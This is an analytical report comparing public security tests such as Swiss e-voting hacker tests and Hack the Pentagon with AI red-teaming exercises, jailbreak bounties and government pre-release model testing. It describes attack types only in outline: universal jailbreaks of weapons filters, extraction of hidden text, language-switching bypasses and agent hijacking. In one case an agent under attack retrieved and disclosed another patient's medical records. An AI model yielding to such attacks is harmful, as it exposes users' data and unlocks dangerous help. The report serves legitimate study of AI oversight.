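International Post Corporation's *Hackers put e-voting system to the test* (2022) reports the 2022 results. Swiss Post's *The key facts about the 2024 e-voting hacker test* and *Final report on the e-voting public intrusion test* (2024) report those for 2024. The latest figures are in *Hacker test passed* (2026), an article by Dauner, a company spokesman.

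Dauner stresses that participation in July 2026 was much higher than in 2025. By the same measure, the number of IP addresses, it was lower than in 2024. This is a poor measure of participation because one person may use several addresses and many visitors may only have looked around.

The most serious flaw reported in 2026 could have interrupted the voting server but did not threaten votes already cast. That year, Swiss Post also gave 20 selected testers more extensive access to the system. Dauner does not say whether these testers found the flaw. If their extra access led to it, earlier findings may have been less serious partly because testers could see less of the system.

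In the recent tests, Swiss Post decides which reports to confirm, so the judging is closer to that of an ordinary bug bounty than it was in 2019. Outsiders can still check its refusals, because its 2024 report has a section on findings it did not accept, and it listed every report from the 2023 test on a public platform. They cannot do this for most of the plans that Brazil's court turned down in 2025.

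### Hack the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense ran the federal government's first bug bounty, Hack the Pentagon, from 18 April to 12 May 2016. It hired HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, to recruit participants and sort their reports. According to the department's *“Hack the Pentagon” Fact Sheet* (2016), the 1,410 participants submitted 1,189 reports, the first after 13 minutes, and the department accepted 138 as valid and unique.

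The pilot cost $150,000. About half went to participants, or roughly $540 per accepted flaw, although one person earned $15,000 for several reports, according to Claims Journal (2016). The department estimated that a comparable audit by an outside firm would have cost over $1 million. It had an interest in presenting the pilot as a bargain, and its estimate is hard to check because an audit might have covered different systems in more depth.

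The repairs were the pilot's most impressive feature. *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites*, by the U.S. Digital Service, the government's in-house technology team, reports that staff stood ready to fix flaws almost as soon as they were reported and held daily calls about progress. They fixed all 138. Earlier security tests had missed these flaws, which is good evidence that the outsiders added something. But neither the fact sheet nor the Digital Service's account classifies the flaws by severity or mentions a public retest like Brazil's, so the public has to rely on the department to know how important the flaws were and how well they were fixed.

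The U.S. Department of Defense also kept the exercise away from critical systems. Participants could attack only five public websites, which the department later described as static and of little operational importance. The pilot therefore could not show whether the department's weapons or command systems were secure. *“Hack the Pentagon” Cybersecurity Initiative* (CHIPS, 2016) reports that only US persons could enter and that they had to pass a basic criminal background check to be paid.

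The department later announced a bounty for the Army and adopted a policy that gave anyone a legal way to report flaws in its websites. According to the U.S. Digital Service's *Hacking the Pentagon*, it also hired another company, Synack, to test more sensitive internal systems, using only highly vetted researchers. By the time of that account, more than 2,000 researchers had submitted over 400 unique flaws. Some secrecy is unavoidable here, but it means that fewer outsiders can judge how well the more important systems were tested.

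### How the yield of a bug bounty changes

A falling number of findings, which organizers often present as a sign of improvement, may have other explanations. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 public bug bounty programmes on HackerOne. They found that discoveries usually peaked within weeks of launch, then declined roughly in proportion to *t*^−0.4, where *t* is the time since launch. By this formula, a programme finds about 40% as many flaws in its tenth week as in its first, and about 20% as many in its 52nd week.

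The rate of discovery falls slowly enough for later discoveries to add up. If the weekly rate follows *t*^−0.4, the total grows in proportion to *t*^0.6, which has no upper limit. A four-week event would then find only about a fifth of what the same programme would find in a year. This is a rough calculation from an average of mostly commercial programmes, and some did not fit the pattern. Twitter's, for example, produced discoveries at an almost constant rate. The calculation still suggests that a short annual test is a poor substitute for a standing bounty, and that a quiet month late in a programme is weak evidence that no flaws remain.

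Maillart and colleagues found that doubling the number of researchers went with about 2.1 times as many flaws found, while each researcher tended to find a limited number in any one programme. They explain this by differences in skill and outlook, since people who have used up their own ideas are unlikely to find much more. They therefore recommend recruiting newcomers instead of working harder to keep previous participants.

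Researchers also had a financial incentive to move between programmes. Within a single programme, the chance of finding another flaw fell faster than the rewards rose, but researchers who switched could keep their expected earnings up. In the simplest of Maillart and colleagues' models, each new programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports that month to each existing programme. An organizer may therefore receive fewer reports because another company has started a bounty, even if the organizer's own system is no safer.

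Higher rewards can bring better findings. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) studied Google's programme after it raised its top rewards by up to 200% in July 2024. Google received about 37% more bugs per month, but the study could not establish that the higher rewards caused this overall increase. The rise in high-value bugs was clearer. Some came from experienced participants who turned to harder targets, and others from a few very productive newcomers. Most of the research team worked for Google, which gave them unusually detailed data but also an interest in the programme.

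A large number of reports can also include many duplicates. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) puts duplicates at 30–40% of bounty submissions, because several people often find the same flaw and only the first gets paid. Duplicates waste participants' time, but they help show which flaws other people are likely to find. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of the Chromium and Firefox browsers, argues that counting flaws cannot measure a programme's benefit, because the count ignores how likely someone else was to discover them. Fixing a flaw that nobody would have found again achieves little. By this standard, the Swiss shuffling flaw was well worth fixing, since Thomas Haines and Rolf Haenni each found it independently of Lewis's team.

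Given these results, the rise in confirmed Swiss findings from one in 2024 to six in 2026 could reflect new weaknesses in the software, better-paid or better-equipped participants, or the deeper access. It does not by itself show that the system had become less secure.

### Comparing the rules and the results

The table compares the first exercise in each place by the five features.

| | Washington, 2010 | Switzerland, 2019 | Pentagon, 2016 |
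|---|---|---|---|
| Organizer | The election board that planned to use the system | Federal and cantonal authorities, with Swiss Post running the system | The department that owned the websites |
| Entry | Anyone | Anyone who registered and accepted the rules | US persons, with a background check before payment |
| Scope | A complete trial system with open source code | Attacks on the voting infrastructure, but not flaws found only by reading code | Five public websites |
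| Judging | Officials, who examined their own servers | A hired security company, with official oversight | HackerOne and the department |
| Publication and retest | A paper by the attackers and a report by the Board; no retest, because the Board dropped the system | An official report; later tests of a redesigned system | Totals for reports, repairs and costs; no public retest |

The most serious findings, in Washington and in the Swiss source code, came from academic specialists who could read the code and were free to publish. Money does not seem to have been decisive, since the Swiss researchers worked outside the test that offered the rewards. Having many participants did not guarantee serious findings either. Washington's result depended on a single university team, and more than a thousand people or teams logged in to the Swiss test without reporting a critical flaw.

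The Pentagon repaired flaws quickly, with staff ready, a limited set of websites and daily contact between the people involved. Swiss Post's supplier also fixed the first source-code flaw quickly, but the wider problems led to a redesign that took years. Washington made no repairs before the election and withdrew the online ballot return instead. This was probably the safest choice with so little time left, so repair speed is not always a good measure of how well an authority responds.

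These three cases cannot show which feature caused which result, because the exercises differed in all five features as well as in the type of system, the year and the participants' skill. A public website, for example, is easier to repair than an election's cryptography. The authorities also used different standards for accepting a finding, so the Pentagon's 138 flaws and Switzerland's 16 are not comparable. These exercises are well known partly because their results were striking, and dull or badly run ones may have left little record.

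The best comparison comes from Switzerland in 2019, when people attacked the running voting system and read its code during the same weeks. The attacks led to no critical findings, while the code reading led to three. This is fairly strong evidence that publishing the code exposed problems the attack test missed. But the readers included some of the world's leading experts on voting cryptography, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from access to the code and how much from their expertise. An organizer could separate the two by giving the source code to a random half of the teams attacking the same system.

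## Public attack exercises on AI systems

Governments usually don't own the AI models they invite people to attack. Companies build the models and volunteer them, a nonprofit or contractor often runs the event, and the government contributes its name, money, staff or choice of topics. The companies then decide whether to repair any flaws, whereas the TSE and the Pentagon own the systems they open to attack and can order their engineers to repair them.

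Some of these exercises have attracted far more people than Brazil's and covered more languages and kinds of harm, but they have shown less clearly which product failed and whether anyone fixed the problem.

### Las Vegas, 2023

The White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023) that leading AI developers had agreed to a public evaluation of their models at DEF CON that August. AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence organized the event. Mislove, who worked in the White House science office, wrote in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023) that the office had helped the organizers design it. The National Science Foundation also supported the event.

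According to the organizers' press release on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people attacked models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, over two and a half days. Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop to attempt as many of the 21 tasks as possible. Some tasks concerned security, such as getting a model to disclose a hidden credit card number. Others concerned false information about law or politics, or claims that some groups of people are worth less than others. Independent judges reviewed the successful submissions and awarded points.

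The exercise was less thorough than its turnout suggests. If each person used one full session, the participants spent about 1,870 hours on eight models, or roughly 230 per model. The 26 people at Brazil's 2025 test had 41 hours each, or nearly 1,070 in total, for one set of election programs. They had also been able to read the source code beforehand.

The Las Vegas participants also spread their effort unevenly. The organizers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, show 2,350 conversations about the hidden card number but only 414 about differences between languages. Participants submitted 6,384 conversations as successes, and the organizers accepted 2,702 of them, or 42%, although the slides give the rate as 45.39%.

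ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* breaks the results down by task. Judges accepted 76% of the submissions that claimed to show faulty arithmetic and 61% of those about invented places. They accepted more than half of the submissions in the two tasks that involved protecting information or permissions, but only 20% of those that tried to make a model excuse human rights violations. One well-known type of attack failed in all 580 attempts.

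People submitted only the conversations they considered successful, so the 76% figure does not mean that the models got three-quarters of all sums wrong. It is also easier to judge whether a sum is wrong than whether an answer excuses an abuse. Companies have long since replaced the models, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

### What the Las Vegas report left out

The organizers published a transparency report in 2024 and made the conversations available to researchers. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the report's summary, according to which the dataset does not identify the company behind each answer. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied complete services with extra layers of protection. Readers of the data therefore cannot tell which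 model was easiest to break, and a company with a poor result faced little public pressure to improve.

Employees of Google and Cohere, two of the companies whose models were attacked, helped write the report. The companies, civil society groups and public bodies that had helped design the exercise could also review it before publication. The report describes its analysis as independent, and company staff may well have helped their co-authors understand the data. But a joint report hides the kind of disagreement that Brazil's two separate committee reports showed.

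Mislove wrote that the organizers would give the companies the data so they could improve their models. The organizers also promised research findings, a public dataset and the transparency report, but not an account of what the companies fixed. The exercise may have led to many fixes, but outsiders had no way to count or check them.

### South Korea

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT hosted the country's first exercise of this kind in Seoul on 11 April 2024, with a conference on AI safety the next day. Smart City Korea's *Gen AI Korea 2024 Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) names a telecommunications technology association and an industry council as the organizers. About 700 members of the public attacked models from the Korean companies Naver, SK Telecom, Upstage and 42Maru, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver HyperCLOVA X Scores Higher in Safety Evaluation Than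 Other LLMs*.

NAVER's *Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge 2024* (2024) describes the company as the event's principal partner, so one of the companies under attack was also a main backer. This is not necessarily a problem, since the TSE also pays for attacks on its own system, but it makes a public record of the findings more important. A limited search found no count of accepted findings and no report of repairs.

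The ministry went on to support other events, including a challenge planned for a Barcelona trade fair in March 2025, with models from South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia. The country's AI safety institute was another sponsor. According to VentureSquare's *SelectStar to Host 'Global AI Red Team Challenge' at MWC 2025*, the company SelectStar would run the platform, set the problems and review the responses. Giving one contractor all three jobs is efficient, but it removes a check on how that contractor defines success.

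In December 2025, the ministry co-hosted a hacking competition that covered both the use of AI in security and the security of AI. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Used to Prevent Hacking... World's First "Hacking Defense Competition" Held* (2025) reports that participants solved prepared problems in an isolated cloud environment. A competition like this can train people and identify talent, but it reveals little about any product in public use. On 7 July 2026, the ministry and the country's internet security agency published a guide to AI security red teaming, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Korea Ministry of Science and ICT and Korea Internet and Security Agency* (2026).

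### Singapore's search for cultural bias

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency that regulates and promotes the digital economy, ran a narrower exercise with Humane Intelligence in late 2024. Participants looked for cultural bias in four models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama, Cohere's Aya and AI Singapore's SEA-LION. In November, 54 people from nine Asian countries, mostly experts in language and culture, came to Singapore for the first round. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online in December. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) covers both rounds.

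Before the first round, the experts discussed which stereotypes mattered most in their countries. They started from a standard set of bias tests designed for English speakers in the United States. Indian participants added caste, South Koreans added physical appearance, and Vietnamese participants pointed out that bias in their country tends to favour the old over the young.

| Round | Answers flagged as biased | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
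|---|---|---|---|
| In person, November 2024 | 2,209 | 1,335 | 60% |
| Online, December 2024 | 3,104 | 1,887 | 61% |

Gender bias was the largest category in the first round, with 26% of accepted findings. Participants obtained 86% of the accepted answers with a single prompt, but the scoring rewarded short conversations because IMDA wanted material for simple automated tests.

IMDA told participants to behave like ordinary users, not attackers, and concluded that bias is not uncommon in everyday use. However, participants earned points for each biased answer and bonuses for variety, so they had a reason to keep looking until they found one. The exercise shows that ordinary-looking questions can produce biased answers, but not how often a person without that incentive would receive one.

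In the first round, 69% of the accepted findings were in regional languages and 31% in English. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, though it acknowledges that participants' language skills affected the result. A proper comparison would also require the number of attempts in each language.

The choice of models also adds uncertainty. IMDA assigned models to countries partly by the languages each model officially supported, but it explains in a footnote that it had researched language support for different versions of Aya and Llama than the ones participants attacked.

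Judging the answers was the hardest part of the project. An annotator from each country's language community scored the regional-language answers, and IMDA staff scored those in English. They had to label each answer harmful or not harmful, and some would have preferred a sliding scale. In one borderline case, a model suggested that a man from the Indian state of Bihar look for a partner in Bihar's cities. A participant flagged this as regional bias, but IMDA thought it might reflect a common preference.

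Some questions also forced a model to choose between two groups. IMDA suspected that the model might have picked whichever group came first, which would not reveal a prejudice. Acceptance rates varied widely between countries and languages, and differences in annotators' standards may explain part of this.

IMDA published these problems along with its method and its instructions to participants and annotators. It was more candid than the Brazilian evaluators, who treated questions from participants as proof of security. But IMDA's next steps were to turn the data into benchmarks and automate more of the testing, and did not include retesting the four models.

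### Singapore's 2026 exercise

For its second exercise, in January 2026, IMDA chose a target that was easier to judge. More than 80 invited testers from 14 countries tried to extract protected information from simulated AI applications. IMDA ran the exercise with Terra Systems, a private security company. The French and South Korean AI institutes sent observers, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), a short summary published before the full report.

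The testers had three hours for seven challenges in English and the same seven in a regional language. Each application contained a hidden piece of text, and an attack succeeded if the tester retrieved it, so nobody had to judge whether an answer was harmful. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), published in June, gives the share of attempts that succeeded in four broad categories of attack.

| Category | English | Regional languages |
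|---|---|---|
| Differences between languages | 48% | 59% |
| Unusual forms of text | 22% | 53% |
| Social and cultural framing | 38% | 26% |
| Misleading context | 46% | 47% |

GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) reports that the applications were far more secure in English, but the figures clearly support this for only one category. In another, the attack success rate was almost the same in English as in other languages, and attacks that relied on social or cultural framing worked better in English. The regional figures are also averages over all the countries, so they can hide large differences between languages.

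In some individual cases, the gap between languages was larger. One participant needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to extract the text from an application in English, but got it immediately in Khmer. A single case like this doesn't show how large the gap usually is.

The applications ran on only two models, one from Google's Gemma family and one from AI Singapore that, judging by its name, belongs to the same family. Some had hardly any safeguards because the organizers wanted an easy level for beginners. The success rates therefore do not estimate how often an attack would work against a bank's or a ministry's chatbot.

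The design had another advantage, however, because the organizers had built the weaknesses themselves and knew what there was to find. Every tester completed at least one challenge in each language, but only six completed all 14. The result suggests that a single tester with three hours will usually miss something, even after training and in an application designed to be breakable. A group will do better, since only one member has to find each weakness.

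With no commercial product to repair afterward, IMDA recommended safeguards to developers in general and advised them to test the same request repeatedly.

### NIST's two exercises and an unpublished report

The US standards agency NIST set up the Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme to examine AI applications in realistic use. NIST's *Evaluation Plan* invited anyone who could submit a suitable AI application and follow the rules to take part, and said the pilot would be much smaller than the first full evaluation.

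As part of the pilot, Humane Intelligence organized an online attack exercise in September and October 2024. Any US resident aged 18 or over could enter, and 457 people enrolled, according to Kennedy and colleagues. Participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel assistant produce false or nonsensical plans, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers. A rule against revealing spoilers can stand in for rules about more dangerous information. Because spoilers are harmless, an organizer can recruit widely and publish freely.

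NIST's report on the pilot, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes how the agency evaluated seven applications from five organizations in those three scenarios. The evaluation combined attack sessions with model tests and trials with ordinary users.

The other exercise took place in person during a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, in October 2024. According to Kennedy and colleagues, it tested office software and other AI products from four owners, who had applied to take part. The organizers chose the attackers from the 30 best performers online and divided them into two teams. The teams looked for failures in six categories of risk and judged whether NIST's own list of AI risks was useful for such work. Testing the list was a good idea because governments rarely get to watch people apply the guidance they publish.

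The findings never became public in full. *Wired* published a story about the exercise in August 2025, and The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that around 40 researchers found 139 new ways to get past the systems' safeguards. In *unofficial publication* (2025), a post on a university blog, a participant confirms that the testers wrote a report on the weaknesses and that it was never published. The participant notes that this was in January 2025, when the US presidency changed hands, and leaves readers to draw their own conclusions.

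The participant's account is good evidence that someone withheld the report, but much weaker evidence of why. Political pressure is plausible given the timing, but a product owner's objection or worries about revealing attacks could also explain the decision. The organizers could have addressed those worries by publishing only counts and categories. Kennedy and colleagues presented the exercise at the same conference a year later, but their paper gives no count of weaknesses and does not name the government partner, which The Decoder identifies as NIST.

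This exercise recruited proven testers, gave them real products and apparently produced many findings, but it gave the public almost no evidence about those products. An organizer can reduce the risk of findings going unpublished by announcing a publication date before the event, as the TSE does. The organizer may still not publish, but outsiders can then tell that a report is missing, as with Brazil's 2025 edition.

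### The agent competition of 2025

The UK's AI Security Institute backed the largest of these exercises by number of attempts. The company Gray Swan ran it online from 8 March to 6 April 2025, offering cash prizes to people who could make AI agents misbehave. Participants tried to elicit 44 kinds of harmful behaviour from 22 models. The organizers hid the models' names and released the behaviours in four waves. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successful attacks.

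About 3.4% of attempts therefore succeeded. This is not a failure rate for ordinary use, because the attackers chose their own inputs. Nor do the 62,000 successes represent that many separate flaws. Gray Swan paid $171,800, or less than $3 per success, whereas the Pentagon's 2016 pilot paid around $540 for each unique flaw. The two programmes had different payment rules, but the gap suggests that many successful attacks exploited the same weaknesses.

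Attacks on agents can do more harm because agents can act as well as answer. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the competition, includes a case in which an assistant used a tool to retrieve another patient's medical records and disclosed them. It is easier to judge whether an agent took such an action than whether a text is offensive.

The organizers' platform also feeds successful attacks into benchmarks and public rankings, so developers and outsiders can try old attacks on newer models. This is the closest any of these exercises comes to Brazil's Confirmation Test. But a stored attack can't be adapted to the repair the way a returning participant can adapt theirs, and a developer who has seen it can train a model to resist it without removing the underlying weakness.

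### The case for breadth

The organizers' main argument for public exercises is that they bring in people companies do not employ. ITPro Today reports that Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence, thinks the public brings more diverse perspectives than a typical professional team. Kennedy and colleagues add that a country can draw on its whole population for testers who know local norms, and that such exercises can help smaller companies that cannot afford to run their own.

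The Las Vegas organizers worked hard to recruit such people. They brought in 220 students, mostly from community colleges, and a group called Black Tech Street led more than 60 residents of Greenwood, a historically Black district of Tulsa. Shivaram (2023), in *AI is biased. The White House is working with hackers*, describes how Kelsey Davis, the founder of a Tulsa technology company, was elated when blatant racism appeared on the screen, which for a tester was a finding.

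Singapore provides the best evidence for testing AI systems from outside. A tester in California might not think to ask about caste, and would probably not know which regions of South Korea attract which stereotypes. In 2026, Vietnamese testers quickly found an approach that worked in Vietnamese, but it did not work as well in Malay. A company therefore cannot test one Asian language and assume the results apply to the others.

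The same problem has appeared in a working product. IMDA officials told GovInsider about a Thai bank that submitted a staff-benefits chatbot to a government testing programme. Testers used Thai, Thai in Roman letters, English and a mixture of the two languages. The chatbot was meant only to explain benefits, but when asked a question in Thai, it named particular shares in a way users could take as investment advice.

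It is harder to show that company testers had missed these problems. None of the exercises gave the same models to a company's own team for comparison, and companies may have known about some weaknesses without fixing them. An organizer could check by asking each developer for a sealed list of known weaknesses before the event and opening it afterward. The findings not on the list would be the ones the outsiders had added.

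Broad participation also has a drawback. Thousands of newcomers with less than an hour each are likely to find common failures, and many will find the same ones. They are less likely to find a rare flaw that requires weeks of preparation. A reasonable compromise may be to combine a large open group with a smaller, more skilled one, as Singapore's 2024 exercise and the NIST pair did. IMDA worked with a small group of specialists before opening the Singapore exercise to a larger group, and the Arlington organizers used an open competition to identify people for a harder test.

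### "Security theater"

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, question how much weight policymakers should put on such tests. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI mentioned red teaming eight times, yet the researchers found that practitioners differ over its purpose, what they test, who does the testing and what happens to the results. They accept that red teaming can be useful, but argue that presenting it as a remedy for every risk comes close to security theater, measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer.

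The criticism applies most clearly to the Las Vegas event. If one of the eight models had been far more dangerous than the others, users could not have identified it from the published data, because the companies' names had been removed. Companies also did not have to fix any particular weakness before selling their models. Researchers could learn about chatbots in general from the exercise, but it could not give anyone a good reason to trust a specific chatbot.

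The organizers can fairly reply that they did not set out to certify products. Kennedy and colleagues write that red teaming is no silver bullet. Mislove hoped the event would help create norms for continuous outside testing and make more people familiar with such testing, and it did lead to imitations. An exercise with those aims is not theater if its organizers are clear about them, but it becomes theater when a government or company cites the number of participants as proof that the models are safe.

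DEF CON's follow-up event in August 2024 tied findings more closely to a decision about whether to change a model's public documentation. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes the follow-up as less flashy and more procedural than the White House-backed event. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), 495 hackers examined OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They earned money if they showed that its documentation needed to change, for example because it omitted a hazard. A panel from the model's own safety programme decided whether a change was needed.

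Developers cannot repair every weakness in a language model, but with this approach they can at least warn people about the weaknesses that remain. Outsiders can also compare the documentation from before and after the event. The panel is the weak point, because a developer's staff may be reluctant to add embarrassing warnings. A mixed committee like Brazil's would be more convincing.

### How the exercises compare with Brazil's

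AI exercises improve on Brazil's test mainly in how participants enter. Participants did not have to submit a plan to the owner's staff for approval, so developers could not screen out the most threatening ideas beforehand. Developers could still limit the test by choosing whether to volunteer a model and sometimes which version. The TSE cannot withhold its voting machines from testing as easily, although it held the 2021 test without the newest model of the machine.

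Brazil follows up on attacks better than the AI exercises do. Its reports identify the component that failed, and its Confirmation Test brings the original participants back to attack the repaired system. A limited search found no AI exercise that did the same with a repaired model. Testers would have to repeat each attack many times, but computers can do most of that work. A larger obstacle is that the organizers don't control the models. A government could require companies to commit to repairs and retesting as a condition of taking part, though some companies might then stay away.

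In the table, a dash marks missing information.

| Exercise | Organizer | Entry | Scope | Judging | Publication and retest | Compared with Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, 2023 | Three private groups, with White House help | Conference visitors and invited community groups | 21 tasks on eight developers' models | Independent judges | Report and data without company names; no retest found | More open entry, but readers cannot tell which product failed |
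| South Korea, 2024 | Science ministry as host, with industry bodies | About 700 members of the public | Models from four Korean companies | — | — | Many more participants, but a much thinner record |
| Singapore, 2024 | IMDA and Humane Intelligence | 54 people in person, 308 online | Cultural bias in four models | Trained annotators, including IMDA staff | Detailed report and instructions; no retest found | More candid about doubtful findings, but weaker on repairs |
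| NIST online, 2024 | NIST and Humane Intelligence | Any adult US resident | Three everyday uses of AI | — | Report on the whole pilot; no retest found | No approval of plans, but no public check on repairs |
| Arlington, 2024 | Humane Intelligence and a government partner | Top performers from the online exercise | Products from four owners | — | Report on the weaknesses withheld | Skilled attackers and real products, but far less publication |
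| Agent competition, 2025 | Gray Swan, with the UK's AI Security Institute | Online participants worldwide | 44 harmful behaviours in 22 models | — | Paper and totals; stored attacks available for later tests | Longer and much larger, but without a known retest by the finders |
| Singapore, 2026 | IMDA and Terra Systems | More than 80 invited testers | Leaks from simulated applications | Success meant retrieving the hidden text | Report with success rates; no product to repair | Clearer results, but no evidence about a system in public use |

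## Company bug bounties and private access to frontier models

AI companies also let outsiders test their models by running bug bounties and by giving government institutes and independent evaluators private access to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. These testers may get more time and deeper access than participants in a public attack exercise, sometimes before a model's release. But the company usually chooses who takes part, and the public often learns little about the results.

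### Anthropic's bounties

Anthropic pays people to find universal jailbreaks, methods that get past a model's safeguards across many topics. It used such a bounty to test prototype filters meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 participants received ten forbidden questions and had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer all of them in detail. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months, and nobody found a universal jailbreak.

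In February 2025, Anthropic put a later version of the filters online as a public challenge with eight levels. Of the 339 participants, four teams passed every level and earned a total of $55,000, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. One team used a universal jailbreak, another used a borderline-universal one, and the other two combined several methods.

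Anthropic had changed the filters between the two tests, so the first group may not have missed anything. Still, the second result shows that a clean result may indicate little about how the next version will hold up or what the next group of attackers will find. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation of filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. This large improvement is compatible with the four teams' success, because the percentage describes the attacks that Anthropic tried and the teams could keep inventing new ones.

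In a further round in May 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of filters it had not yet released. Researchers had to apply for an invitation, which allowed the company to give them timely feedback, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). Testing before release lets engineers repair a flaw before anyone exploits it. When the round closed, Anthropic moved the participants to another invitation-only programme, for Claude Opus 4, but its notice of the change gave no results.

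### OpenAI's bounties

In March 2026, OpenAI launched a public bounty for safety problems that do not count as ordinary security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). It covers hijacked agents, leaks of company information and ways to evade account restrictions. The top payment is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

A hijacking attack qualifies for OpenAI's bug bounty only if it works at least half the time. This saves OpenAI's staff from investigating flukes, but it also excludes some attacks that matter. If an attack works one time in ten, someone who can get it in front of a thousand agents will hijack about a hundred of them.

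OpenAI's public bounty excludes jailbreaks, but the company pays for the most dangerous ones through private programmes, including one for biological risks. In April 2026, it offered $25,000 to the first person who could make GPT-5.5 answer five biosafety questions with a single prompt. Only the desktop version of the coding tool Codex was in scope, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). If nobody had succeeded, that would therefore have been little evidence that the same model was secure in ChatGPT.

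In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the biological bounty into a permanent private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Applicants submit their name, affiliation and experience, and must sign a non-disclosure agreement if accepted. OpenAI promised to tell participating researchers about later changes in scope, so the public may not know which models the bounty currently covers.

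The table compares these programmes, and a dash marks missing information.

| Programme | Entry | Scope | Top reward | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, prototype filters | Invited participants | Ten forbidden questions | — | 183 participants; no universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Public online challenge | Eight levels of questions | — | 339 participants; four teams passed every level |
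| Anthropic, May 2025 | Invitation after an application | Filters not yet released | $25,000 | — |
| OpenAI safety bounty, 2026 | Public | Agents, company information and accounts, but not jailbreaks | $7,500 | — |
| OpenAI biological bounty, from July 2026 | Application and non-disclosure agreement | Universal jailbreaks for biological risks | $50,000 | — |

OpenAI has a good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret if it could help someone make a biological weapon. That reason does not justify withholding the number of participants, the hours they spent or the number of rewards. Anthropic published such figures for tests of the same kind of danger. Without these figures from OpenAI, an outsider cannot tell whether nobody has defeated its safeguards, several people have, or hardly anyone has tried.

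### What the American institute receives

Developers also give models to AI institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

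The three companies in MeriTalk's title signed in May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that their agreements cover tests before and after release, and that the developers may supply models with some or all of the safeguards removed. Testers can use such a model to measure what it could do for someone who had got past its safeguards, and can separately test how hard those safeguards are to get past. Participants in a public exercise usually see only the finished product, so they may mistake a dangerous model with good filters for a harmless one.

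The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. This is far more than any public exercise has done with unreleased systems.

A separate presidential order created a voluntary 30-day window for national security agencies to examine the models with the strongest hacking abilities. It gave them no power to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House finalized a framework for voluntary testing in August but had not published it by 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports. By contrast, Brazil's court publishes its rules before each test, so critics can object to them.

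In practice, the government may have more power than the order gives it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays their release. The administration has reportedly rejected or pulled back several models. VandeHei does not name them, so outsiders can't judge whether these decisions were sensible. If the account is right, private testing has had a much greater effect on what companies release than any public exercise has.

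### Who controls testing and publication

Britain's AI Security Institute also tests leading models before release, but it needs the developers' cooperation. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until it had taken steps to secure American systems, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, describes the request as a demand that American reviewers go first. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute for the second time in a month.

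The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a newspaper report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The short interruption showed that a foreign government could affect what the British institute receives. Brazil's TSE does not face this problem because it owns the machines it tests.

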